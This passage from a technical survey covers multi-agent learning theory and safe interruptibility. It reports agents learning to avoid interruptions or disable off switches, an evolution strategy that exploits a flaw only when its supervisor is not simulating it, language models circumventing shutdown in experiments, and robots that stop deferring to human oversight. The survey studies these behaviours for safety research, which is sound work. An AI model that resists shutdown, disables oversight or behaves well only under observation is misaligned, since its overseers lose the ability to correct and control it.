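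The new class contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can compute. Leike and colleagues proved that a mixture over all these environments is also in the class, and that a program with the oracle can compute an optimal policy for it. Each agent therefore already considers it possible that its environment contains other Bayesian agents of the same kind.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, improved the proofs and extended them to agents with more than two actions. They also supplied the proof that Bayesian agents in this class satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, which the 2016 paper had only suggested. The guarantees depend on what the agents know and how they choose:

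| What each agent knows | How it chooses | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| **The game and everyone's policies** | Best reply to the others | An exact equilibrium exists, and programs with the oracle can compute it |
| **A repeated game, but not the others' policies** | Best reply to its beliefs | Play comes to resemble an approximate equilibrium |
| **Neither** | Best reply to its beliefs | No guarantee, as the dogmatic agents in matching pennies show |
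| **Neither** | Thompson sampling | The probability that its policy is close to a best reply approaches 1 |

Both impossibility results remain true, but this class does not meet their assumptions. Nachbar's argument requires every randomized strategy in the class to have a deterministic counterpart that only picks actions the original makes reasonably likely, and some randomized strategies here have no such counterpart. Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs that can take any real value in some range. Games in this class have computable payoffs, and a random shift has probability zero of producing a computable number. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle influences the agents' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly tied.

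No ordinary program can replace a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of answers that converges to the right one, with no way to tell how close the latest answer is. Leike and colleagues' method assigns provisional answers to the first k questions and runs each program involved for k steps to check that the answers are consistent. It then extends the answers to k + 1 questions, backtracking if no consistent extension exists. The first ten questions have about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, although the search need not try them all. The method shows that a reflective oracle can be approximated in principle, but not that anyone could build an agent that relies on one.

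A more basic difficulty is that all the agents must use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can settle tied choices differently, so sharing an oracle resembles sharing the agreed selection rule that Nash-Q needed. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

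### Thompson sampling

In an unknown game, agents need to try some actions that seem suboptimal under their current beliefs, and Thompson sampling can lead them to do so. Each agent picks an environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current weights, and follows the best policy for that environment for a number of steps. It then updates its weights and picks again. Each stretch must be long enough to cover most of the discounted future, and the uncovered share must shrink to zero over time. With a discount factor of 0.9, 7 steps cover about half of the discounted future and 44 steps cover 99%.

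An agent that gives its partner a 60% chance of being unforgiving will act on the other hypothesis, and defect, in 40% of its stretches. If the partner is an unconditional cooperator, the agent discovers this and then earns 5 per round. The dogmatic agents in matching pennies would also escape, because each would eventually pick an environment in which changing its policy was safe.

However, the agent will also defect against a partner that really is unforgiving. Cooperating does not change the agent's weights, so it is practically certain to defect eventually, after which it can earn only 1 per round. It still meets the theorem's standard, asymptotic optimality, which compares its policy with the best one available given everything that has already happened. Once the partner has stopped cooperating, permanent defection is the best policy. But the agent's policy regret, which includes the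 lost cooperation, grows without limit. No learning rule can avoid this against both types of partner, so the theorem's guarantee relies on a standard that ignores irreversible mistakes.

The agents may also reach a bad equilibrium. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that two agents using Thompson sampling may not end up cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because constant defection is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

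### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts percepts but treats its own actions as free choices made from outside the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, November 2025) proposes agents that also predict their own actions. Such an agent has beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent, its way of learning, and all the other agents. As with AIXI, nothing in these universes has to be stationary.

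Self-AIXI, an agent design from 2023, uses self-prediction instead of planning. It judges each action by what would follow if the agent then behaved as it predicts it will. Its convergence results assumed that the agent's own policy was among those it considered possible, but nobody had shown a class of policies that met this condition. Wyeth and colleagues later proved that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class.

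For Meulemans and colleagues, the more important consequence is that an agent's own action becomes evidence about what similar agents will do. If an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself and gives probability q to both making the same choice, it expects a payoff of 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating looks better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. With q at 0.9, the agent expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

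When an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, classical game theory recommends defecting, because the agent's choice has no effect on the copy's choice and defecting pays more whatever the copy does. This reasoning follows causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about. Evidential decision theory also counts what the action reveals about the copy's choice, so it can favour cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential view for agents that are part of the world they reason about. They argue that similarities between agents are common, since several AI systems may be copies of one model or have learned similar solutions to the same task. They also prove that a prior favouring simple universes always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment, because a universe of similar agents takes a shorter program to describe than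 one of different agents.

The convergence theorem requires the agents to have a grain of truth. If they do, they approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices correlate with those of others. This is weaker than a best reply to the others' actual policies. For example, an agent that always cooperates never observes how its partner responds to defection, so it may never test its belief that its partner would defect too. An embedded equilibrium (without "subjective") uses the true similarities between the agents instead of their beliefs.

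Meulemans and colleagues again use reflective oracles to provide the grain of truth for a prior over all computable universes, so no program can run their universal agent exactly. They regard the agent as an ideal for studying current AI agents built on large pretrained models, which also predict actions and observations together.

### Planning for the worst

An agent without a reflective oracle will probably meet neighbours that none of its hypotheses describes. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets a hypothesis leave things open. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent evaluates an action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) defines the expectation of a quantity f under a set Ψ as

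E_Ψ[f] = min E_μ[f], taken over every distribution μ in Ψ

Robust MDPs apply the same idea to transition probabilities that lie within known limits. The infra-Bayesian agent considers many such sets of probabilities and learns which of them it can rely on.

In the stag hunt, for example, one hypothesis might be that the partner hunts stag with probability at least 0.9 in every round. Hunting stag then earns at least 3.6 on average, compared with 3 for hunting hare. The hypothesis can be true of a partner that learns, reasons about the agent or is incomputable, because it doesn't describe how the partner decides. The agent still needs a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis doesn't have to describe the partner completely.

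Regret is also measured against a worst case, the most that a single action can guarantee under the hypothesis. If an agent has low regret for every hypothesis it considers, its average reward will be close to or above the highest such guarantee under any true hypothesis. In the stag hunt it would earn at least about 3.6 per round, even if another of its hypotheses allowed the partner to do anything. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning by this worst-case standard.

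An agent that uses a set of distributions still needs to represent how its partner reacts. Suppose the agent's hypotheses about the prisoner's dilemma give only a minimum probability x that the partner cooperates in any round. Cooperating then guarantees 3x and defecting guarantees 1 + 4x, so the agent defects whatever x is, and against tit-for-tat it eventually earns 1 per round. If the agent chooses its behaviour in blocks of ten rounds, it can adopt the hypothesis that the partner cooperates whenever the agent cooperated in the previous round, and may do anything otherwise. Ten rounds of cooperation then guarantee 27 and ten rounds of defection guarantee only 10, so the agent cooperates with tit-for-tat. With no other hypothesis, it would also cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, earning 30 per block when defecting would earn 50.

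## Interruptibility with several learners

An operator sometimes has to stop a learning agent or take control of it. If interruptions reduce the agent's reward, it may learn to avoid them, for example by staying away from places where operators tend to intervene. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong showed how a single agent can learn without learning to avoid interruptions. Their solution does not carry over directly to several learners, because each one also learns from the others' interruptions.

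### The robot that stays inside

Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes to go out, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers care more about the boxes outside. Its model of the task includes the person's behaviour, as an induced MDP always does.

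To keep interruptions out of the task, Orseau and Armstrong treat them as changes to the agent's own policy. After history h, the agent takes action a with probability

θ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h)

Here π is the agent's learned base policy, and π_INT is the interruption policy, such as standing still. I(h) indicates whether to interrupt the agent, for instance because an operator has pressed a button, and θ is the probability that the agent then complies. In the warehouse, returning without a box becomes the robot's own action, so the reward of zero counts against that action and not against carrying boxes. This works only if the agent's own actions could have done everything the operator does. It fails if someone locks the warehouse door, because that changes the rules of the environment.

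A base policy is safely interruptible if the agent, after many interruptions, still learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. More exactly, for every I and every π_INT there must be a sequence of θ that rises to 1 and for which

V*(hₜ) − V_π(hₜ) → 0

The history hₜ is what the interrupted agent has experienced by step t. V* is the highest value it could obtain from then on without interruptions, and V_π is the value its base policy would obtain. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the gap between V* and V_π, averaged over time, approach zero. Both values start from the same history, so the definition, like the standard for Thompson sampling, does not count earlier irreversible mistakes.

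The agent cannot comply with every interruption from the start, because an operator who interrupted it at every visit to some state would prevent it from exploring there. Orseau and Armstrong allow, for example, the schedule θ = 1 − 1/log t, under which the agent still ignores about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. With a smaller constant, the agent ignores fewer interruptions but explores more slowly. The agent can comply every time if the operator leaves it alone often enough in every state.

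### A two-state example

An agent that maximizes the reward it receives is not safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong show this with an example that has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. Action a earns a reward of 1 in both states. In state 1, a leads to state 2, where an interruption can force the agent to take action b and earn 0. In state 1, b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in state 1, where nobody interrupts it.

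- **Without interruptions,** always taking a earns 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.
- **With frequent interruptions,** where θ is at least 0.5, the same policy earns at most 1.75 from state 1. It earns 1 immediately, at most 0.25 in the next step after discounting, and at most 0.5 in all later steps together.
- **Avoiding interruptions** by always taking b in state 1 earns 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8.

The reward-maximizing agent therefore stays in state 1. Its policy is worth 0.2 less than the best policy without interruptions, and this gap never closes. The agent is correct that avoidance earns more, but safe interruptibility requires it to disregard this fact.

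### On-policy and off-policy learning

Q-learning meets this requirement in a finite MDP. It is off-policy, meaning it can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows a different one. Its update uses the value of the best action in the next state, even if an operator is about to force another. In the two-state example, it values a in state 1 at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and b at 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so it learns to take a. Interruptions change how often Q-learning updates each entry but not the average of the samples, so its convergence theorem still applies if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

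Sarsa, another standard algorithm, is on-policy, so it learns the value of the policy that the agent is actually following. It uses the agent's next action a′ where Q-learning takes a maximum:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

If an interruption forces a′, the low value of a′ lowers the estimate for the action that led there. As θ approaches 1 in the example, Sarsa's estimate for a in state 1 falls to 1.5 or less, so it learns to take b. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe-Sarsa fixes this by drawing a′ from the base policy, even when the agent actually took a different action. The estimates then converge to the same values as without interruptions.

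### Which results need fixed rules

Orseau and Armstrong define safe interruptibility for complete histories, so the definition itself does not assume an MDP. Their theorems about practical algorithms do.

| Result | Environments it covers | Neighbours it allows |
|---|---|---|
| **The optimal policy without interruptions is safely interruptible** | Any computable environment | Any computable neighbour |
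| **Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible** | Finite MDPs with fixed rules, where every state is reachable from every other | Those whose behaviour is a fixed function of the state |
| **An idealized agent is safely interruptible in the weaker sense** | Deterministic computable environments | Learners that never randomize |

The idealized agent has a list of all deterministic computable environments and follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history. It also explores at random for longer and longer stretches. It only moves down the list and never passes the true environment, so it eventually settles on one entry. If the policy for that entry kept falling clearly short of the optimum, some short sequence of actions would reveal the error. The agent would eventually try that sequence by chance, without interruption, and drop the entry.

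Such an environment can include another agent that runs a deterministic learning algorithm, but not one that explores at random. It also cannot include a second copy of the idealized agent, which is both random and uncomputable.

### When the executed action is not the chosen one

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this analysis to other ways of overriding an agent. Its modified-action MDP is an ordinary MDP with an added function, P(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. Because this function can depend on the whole policy, it can represent a supervisor who checks what the agent would do in other states before letting it act.

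In an ordinary MDP, the policy that maximizes reward also solves the Bellman equation, and Sarsa converges to it. When something modifies the agent's actions, maximizing reward, solving the Bellman equation and running Sarsa can lead to different policies. Q-learning still converges to the best policy for the unmodified MDP, as does "virtual" Sarsa, which updates using a next action drawn from the policy, like Safe-Sarsa. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the executed action, so it accounts for future modifications but not for a modification to its current action. Evolution strategies, which vary whole policies and keep those with the highest reward, account for both. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like off-policy Q-learning, so being on-policy does not determine whether an algorithm ignores interruptions.

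Langlois and Everitt tested these methods on a task that an agent can do in simulation or in reality. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 more in each case. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the agent exploits the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor makes it abort the real task, with a reward of −3. The environment reverses the agent's choice between simulation and reality 10% of the time.

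The table also covers two tests from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. The average rewards for the first task are undiscounted and follow from the policies the agents learned.

| Algorithm | Policy on the supervised task | Average reward | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
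|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Q-learning and virtual Sarsa** | Chooses reality, exploits the flaw in both | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| **Empirical Sarsa** | Chooses simulation, exploits the flaw in both | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| **Evolution strategy** | Chooses reality, exploits the flaw only there | 2.7 | Yes | No |

An honest agent would average a reward of 1.8. The evolution strategy got more by behaving well only in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

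The whisky test shows the drawback of ignoring modifications. Q-learning ignores how drinking affects its later moves for the same reason it ignores the off switch. Designers can correct this by recording the action the agent intended, which treats drunkenness as part of the environment. They therefore have to decide in advance which modifications the agent should learn about.

An appendix to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* shows that empirical Sarsa may also have nothing to converge to. In a similar example with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent can stop and gain 2, stop and lose 2, or continue, which earns 1 and lets it choose again. A supervisor forces it to stop and lose 2 only if its policy is to always continue. If the agent sometimes stops to collect the 2, continuing is worth at least 2.8, so it should always continue. But if it always continues, continuing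 is worth −0.8, so it should stop and collect the 2. No policy is therefore consistent with the action values it produces, even though the supervisor's rule never changes.

### The car that follows too closely

With several learners, an agent can learn from interruptions that happen to another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Each car earns reward for reaching its destination quickly and loses some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision.

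Suppose Bob's car earns a reward of 10 per minute at full speed and 4 while Adam is braking, and loses 1 per minute for following too closely. If Adam brakes a third of the time when the gap is safe but never when Bob's car is too close, keeping a safe distance earns 8 per minute on average and following closely earns 9. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely, and Adam becomes afraid to brake even when there is snow on the road.

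Making Adam's car safely interruptible would not prevent this. Adam's car never resists interruption, and Bob never interrupts his own car. The Q-learning algorithm in Bob's car treats Adam's braking as normal behavior of the car in front and learns from it as it would from any other feature of the environment. El Mhamdi and colleagues add that a malicious driver in front could deliberately use interruptions to teach the car behind dangerous habits.

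The original definition does not apply here because it compares the agent with an optimal policy. The best policy for Bob's car depends on what Adam's car does, and two learners may never settle on an equilibrium that could serve as the benchmark.

### Updates that do not depend on interruptions

El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced the comparison with a condition on each step of learning. Their definition, dynamic safe interruptibility, has two parts. First, for some sequence of θ that rises to 1, the agents must still try every action in every state infinitely often. Second, for each agent i,

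P(Qᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = q | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Qᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = q | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The definition allows interruptions to affect what the agents do. But given the state, the values Qₜ that all the agents have stored at step t, and the action aₜ that agent i records, interruptions must not affect what agent i learns. They therefore cannot create fixed points that the learning rule would not otherwise have. The definition does not specify where learning should end, so it still makes sense when the agents never converge.

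Joint-action learners are safely interruptible if they use an update such as Q-learning's and explore enough. They record every agent's action, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and those actions. An interruption can change which actions occur, but not how the next state and reward depend on them. Ordinary Sarsa is not safely interruptible because its update uses the next action, which an interruption may have forced.

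An independent learner records only its own action, so the rewards it sees for that action also depend on how often operators interrupt the other learners. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a version of the matching game in which both agents earn 1 if they make the same choice and 0 otherwise, and future rewards do not count. In every round, each agent has a probability θ of being interrupted. When interrupted, one agent always takes its first action and the other always takes its second.

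Suppose the partner currently prefers its second action. If the agent takes its first action, it earns 1 only if the partner does the same. For that to happen, the partner must escape interruption (probability 1 − θ), explore at random (probability ε) and pick its first action when it does (probability ½). The agent's chance of earning 1 is therefore

(1 − θ)ε / 2

With ε = 0.1, this chance is 5% without interruptions and 0.5% with θ = 0.9. What the agent learns from taking the same action in the same state therefore depends on θ, which violates the second condition.

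This bias can lead both agents to learn poor policies. With θ = 0.9, the partner takes its second action about 90% of the time, so the agent learns to prefer its own second action. For the same reason, the partner learns to prefer its first. If the interruptions then stop, the agents choose different actions and receive almost no reward until they relearn.

### Discarding interrupted steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by having each agent skip its update whenever any agent was interrupted during the step. In the remaining steps, every agent has followed its own policy, so the probability in the example is ε/2 whatever θ is. They prove that independent learners then satisfy the definition, under the same conditions on exploration and the update rule. Bob's car would no longer learn that following closely is beneficial, because it would skip every step in which Adam had taken over. But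 it would also learn nothing directly from the moments when Adam brakes, which is when a safe distance matters most.

The agents lose a lot of data this way. If operators independently interrupt each of ten agents in 10% of the steps, about 35% of the steps remain. If they interrupt each agent in half of the steps, about one step in a thousand remains.

The agents also need a reliable signal of every interruption, including interruptions of agents they may not be able to observe. Suppose operators interrupt a partner in 90% of rounds and the signal misses a tenth of these interruptions. In every 100 rounds, the agent then learns from the 10 rounds without an interruption and the 9 with an undetected one, so almost half of its data is still contaminated.

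How operators decide when to interrupt also matters. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that discarding steps according to their outcome would introduce a new bias. For example, an agent that discarded every step leading to a crash would learn as if crashes never happened.

A similar problem arises when an operator reacts to what an agent is about to do. *DESTA* (2021) describes a system in which a second learning agent sees the first agent's proposed action and replaces it if it may be unsafe. Suppose a neighbour proposes a dangerous action half of the time and its operator blocks 80% of these proposals. If the other agents discarded the blocked steps, they would see the dangerous action in only 17% of the remaining ones and would underestimate how often the neighbour would act dangerously without its operator. The proof by El Mhamdi and colleagues avoids this case because its interruptions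 do not depend on the action the agent would otherwise have taken.

### Unbiased updates and biased outcomes

As El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge, interruptions can still influence which equilibrium the agents reach, because they change how often the agents try each action in each state. In the penalty game, suppose operators force two of Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learners to take their second actions for the first thousand rounds. Each learner counts its partner's moves and comes to predict the second action, to which its own second action is the best reply. When the operators stop, both learners are likely to stay at the outcome worth 2 instead of reaching one worth 10. The definition allows this because the interruptions never biased an update to the stored values.

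El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest extending the second condition to everything an agent's policy depends on, including its forecasts of other agents. The learners would then have to leave interrupted moves out of their counts, which would prevent this failure. In a game with many states, however, interruptions could still steer the agents towards some states while they settle on an equilibrium.

Operators may also change their pattern of interruptions as they come to trust an agent or grow wary of it. A single Q-learner converges to the same result whatever the pattern, as long as it keeps exploring and the operator affects only its actions. For an algorithm that takes account of interruptions, such as Sarsa or an evolution strategy, the learning target changes with the pattern. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which analyses modified-action MDPs with causal graphs, notes that ignoring how one's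 decisions may be overridden is generally suboptimal. An agent that maximizes reward therefore has a reason to learn its operator's habits, which depend on what the agent does because the operator reacts to it.

Ignoring interruptions can be a disadvantage even with a single learner. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that operators switch off at 2 a.m. every night. The robot should not resist the shutdown, and it should not start a delicate job at 1:59 either. But if it acts as if no interruption will ever come, it has no reason to prepare for one. Orseau and Armstrong leave this problem open.

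### Neural networks and language models

These convergence theorems cover agents that store their values in tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work, and warn that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether methods that search directly for a good policy could easily be made safe. In *Parenting* (2019), the agent learns from a person's choices between clips of its behaviour instead of from a reward for speed. In a gridworld where the agent could press a button to remove the risk of interruption, it did not learn to press it in any of 100 trials. The method assumes that the person would never prefer a clip in which the agent avoids interruption.

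*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studied interruptions of a deep recurrent policy, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The policy steered a simulated drone among ten other aircraft, and a supervisor took over at random times in up to half of the training episodes. Interrupted steps did not directly reinforce the drone's proposed actions, but they still trained its memory and value estimates. Like empirical Sarsa, this arrangement could encourage a drone to avoid future overrides. The random timing gave it little chance to learn that in training, and the experiments measured how well it recovered from overrides, not whether it avoided them.

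Interruptions caused harm even after training had ended, because they changed the history in the drone's memory. Conrad and colleagues simulated each test flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with an override and once without. With a standard recurrent network, only the interrupted flight ended in a collision after the drone regained control in 15% of these pairs. Three networks that also received a signal marking each override reduced this to between 4% and 6%. Wiping the memory when the drone regained control made collisions more frequent. Only the interrupted mission failed in 48% of pairs with one override of 20 steps, compared with about 30% with four overrides of five steps each. The other aircraft changed direction at random and did not react to the drone, so these results do not cover neighbours that learn.

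Researchers have instead mostly tested whether language models follow an instruction to let themselves be shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the shutdown and continued in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

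Thorstad considers this weak evidence of a general tendency, because it comes from a single harmless task and the resistance that persisted was mostly in one model. He also cites a follow-up in which three leading models stopped resisting when told exactly how to comply. The experiment did not train the models on their interruptions, so it does not show whether they would learn to resist from repeated interruptions.

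*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot tamper with them. This protects against an agent disabling its own off switch. It would not have helped Adam, who had working brakes but stopped using them because of what the car behind had learned.

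## Off switches and assistance when the human also learns

A safely interruptible agent accepts interruptions because it learns to act as if none would ever happen again. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that uncertainty about what the human wants can instead give a robot a reason to leave its off switch working. The argument depends on how well the human makes decisions, which can change over time.

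### Deferring to a rational human

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot tries to maximize the human's utility and has three options:

- **Act immediately,** for example by disabling the off switch. This is worth U.
- **Switch itself off.** This is worth 0.
- **Defer,** by proposing the action and waiting. The human either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

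Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Compared with the better of the other two options, deferring gains the robot

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max{ E[U], 0 }

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative. The gain is then

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0) }

A rational human allows good actions and stops bad ones. Deferring to that human is therefore never worse for the robot than acting alone or switching off, and it is better than both whenever the action's value U might be either positive or negative. For example, if the action is worth +3 or −2 with equal odds, acting alone is worth 0.5 and deferring is worth 1.5.

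The robot gains from deferring because the human's decision depends on U. If the human allowed the action with a fixed probability p regardless of U, deferring would be worth pE[U]. This is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0, so the robot would have no reason to defer.

The proof considers a single decision, so it doesn't need the human's behaviour to be stationary. If the human decides correctly today, they are still worth asking, even if their preferences changed yesterday. Stationarity matters when the human makes mistakes, because the robot then has to estimate how often they happen.

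### Humans who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an imperfect human who allows an action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), so mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. With β = 2, the human wrongly blocks an action worth 3 about 18% of the time and wrongly allows one worth −2 about 27% of the time. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

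Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in the human's decision, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. When a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool, it is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler's decisions are poor, so it should not offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot is completely certain of U, deferring is optimal only if the human would make the right decision.

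In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) drop the assumption of a normal distribution and treat a fallible human as a rational player who sometimes maximizes −U instead of U. The robot then needs only five numbers: the probability p that the action is good, its average benefit g if good, its average harm h if bad, and the probabilities c_g and c_b that the human decides correctly in each case.

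Acting: p g − (1 − p) h

Deferring: p c_g g − (1 − p)(1 − c_b) h

(The theorem as printed has c_b instead of 1 − c_b in the last term, but its proof uses the correct version.) Deferring is better than acting if

(1 − p) c_b h > p (1 − c_g) g

In other words, the harm that the human prevents by blocking bad actions must outweigh the benefit lost when they block good ones.

Suppose the human in the +3 or −2 example errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 1.5 − 2.5e, which is more than the 0.5 from acting alone if e is below 0.4. If the human errs only by blocking good actions, deferring is better as long as e is below two thirds. If they err only by allowing bad ones, deferring is worth 1.5 − e, which is never less than 0.5. A human who approves everything therefore gives the robot no reason to disable its off switch, although the switch no longer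 prevents any harm.

The robot can also stop deferring because of its own learning. If it becomes 95% sure that an action is good, and the human errs 10% of the time, deferring would prevent an average of 0.09 in harm but lose 0.285 in benefit, so the robot acts alone. Designers could keep it deferring by making it less certain than its evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes the robot less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

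### A human whose error rate changes

Now suppose the robot faces a long series of these decisions. Whenever it defers, it later learns whether the human was right.

| Human's error probability | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| **0.3** | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| **0.4** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **0.5** | 0.5 | 0.25 |

At first the human is new to the task and errs half the time, so the robot acts alone. The human then gains experience elsewhere, and their error probability falls to 0.1. Deferring would now be worth 1.25, but the robot sees the human's decisions only when it asks for them, so it keeps its old estimate of the error probability and forgoes 0.75 on every decision.

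The robot could avoid this by occasionally deferring to the human as a test. If its early estimate came from 100 decisions and it now defers once in 20 decisions, the human's average error rate falls below 0.4 after about 34 tests, or 680 decisions. Each test lowers the payoff by 0.25 if the human has not improved.

The human may also improve only by practising on the robot's proposals. Suppose their error probability starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.02 with each deferral until it reaches 0.1. Over the first five decisions, a robot that defers earns 0.75 less in total than one that acts alone. It makes up the difference by the eleventh decision, and from the twenty-first onwards it earns 1.25 per decision. Acting alone is not performatively optimal here, but it is performatively stable, because a robot that never defers is correct that deferring to the human as they are now would earn less.

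The reverse case, in which a good human grows careless, is easier to detect because the robot is already deferring and sees the mistakes. Suppose the human's error probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.5 after 1,000 decisions. A robot that averages over all past decisions will keep deferring for another 3,000, losing 0.25 on each. A robot that averages over only the last 50 will stop deferring about 38 decisions after the jump.

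However, the robot can misjudge a human who has not changed if it relies on a short record. Someone with an error probability of 0.3 is worth deferring to, but in any 50 decisions they have about a 5% chance of making more than 20 mistakes. This will eventually happen, and the robot will stop deferring. It then collects no evidence that could correct its underestimate, whereas it can correct an overestimate because it keeps deferring and observing the human's decisions.

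After a hundred good proposals in a row, a person might start approving everything without checking. The robot would do no worse than if it acted alone, so its reward would give it no reason to restore the oversight.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left repeated decisions to future work. They also pointed out that the human is the robot's only source of information in their game. With another source, a robot might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

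### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined in general form. An assistance game is a Markov game in which a human and a robot share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start and it never changes, while the robot has only a prior over θ and must learn about it from what the human does.

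Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard way to infer a reward function from behaviour, assumes that the person acts optimally, as if no robot were watching. If the person does act this way, inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response, but acting this way is not generally the person's best response to a robot that is learning.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, so working alone they would make two paperclips. A robot that took this as a sign that paperclips are better would make 90 more, for a total value of 47.84 including the human's two. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot infers that the human values both about equally, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51.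 People therefore have a reason to change their behaviour once they know that a robot is learning from it.

One way to solve an assistance game is to plan for both players at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this reduces the game to a POMDP with a single decision-maker. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes the hidden state as the state of the world combined with θ. At each step, the decision-maker chooses the robot's action and a rule for what the human should do for each possible θ. In a kitchen where θ is one of ten recipes and the human has five possible actions, there are 5¹⁰ such rules, or almost ten million. The solution also helps only if the human follows their half of the plan.

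The alternative is to fix the human's policy, π_H(a_H | s, θ), and find the robot's best response. Averaging over the human's actions leaves the robot with a single-agent problem, like an induced MDP. But the robot cannot see θ, so this problem is a POMDP. After each human action, the robot updates its belief b about θ:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) π_H(a_H | s, θ)

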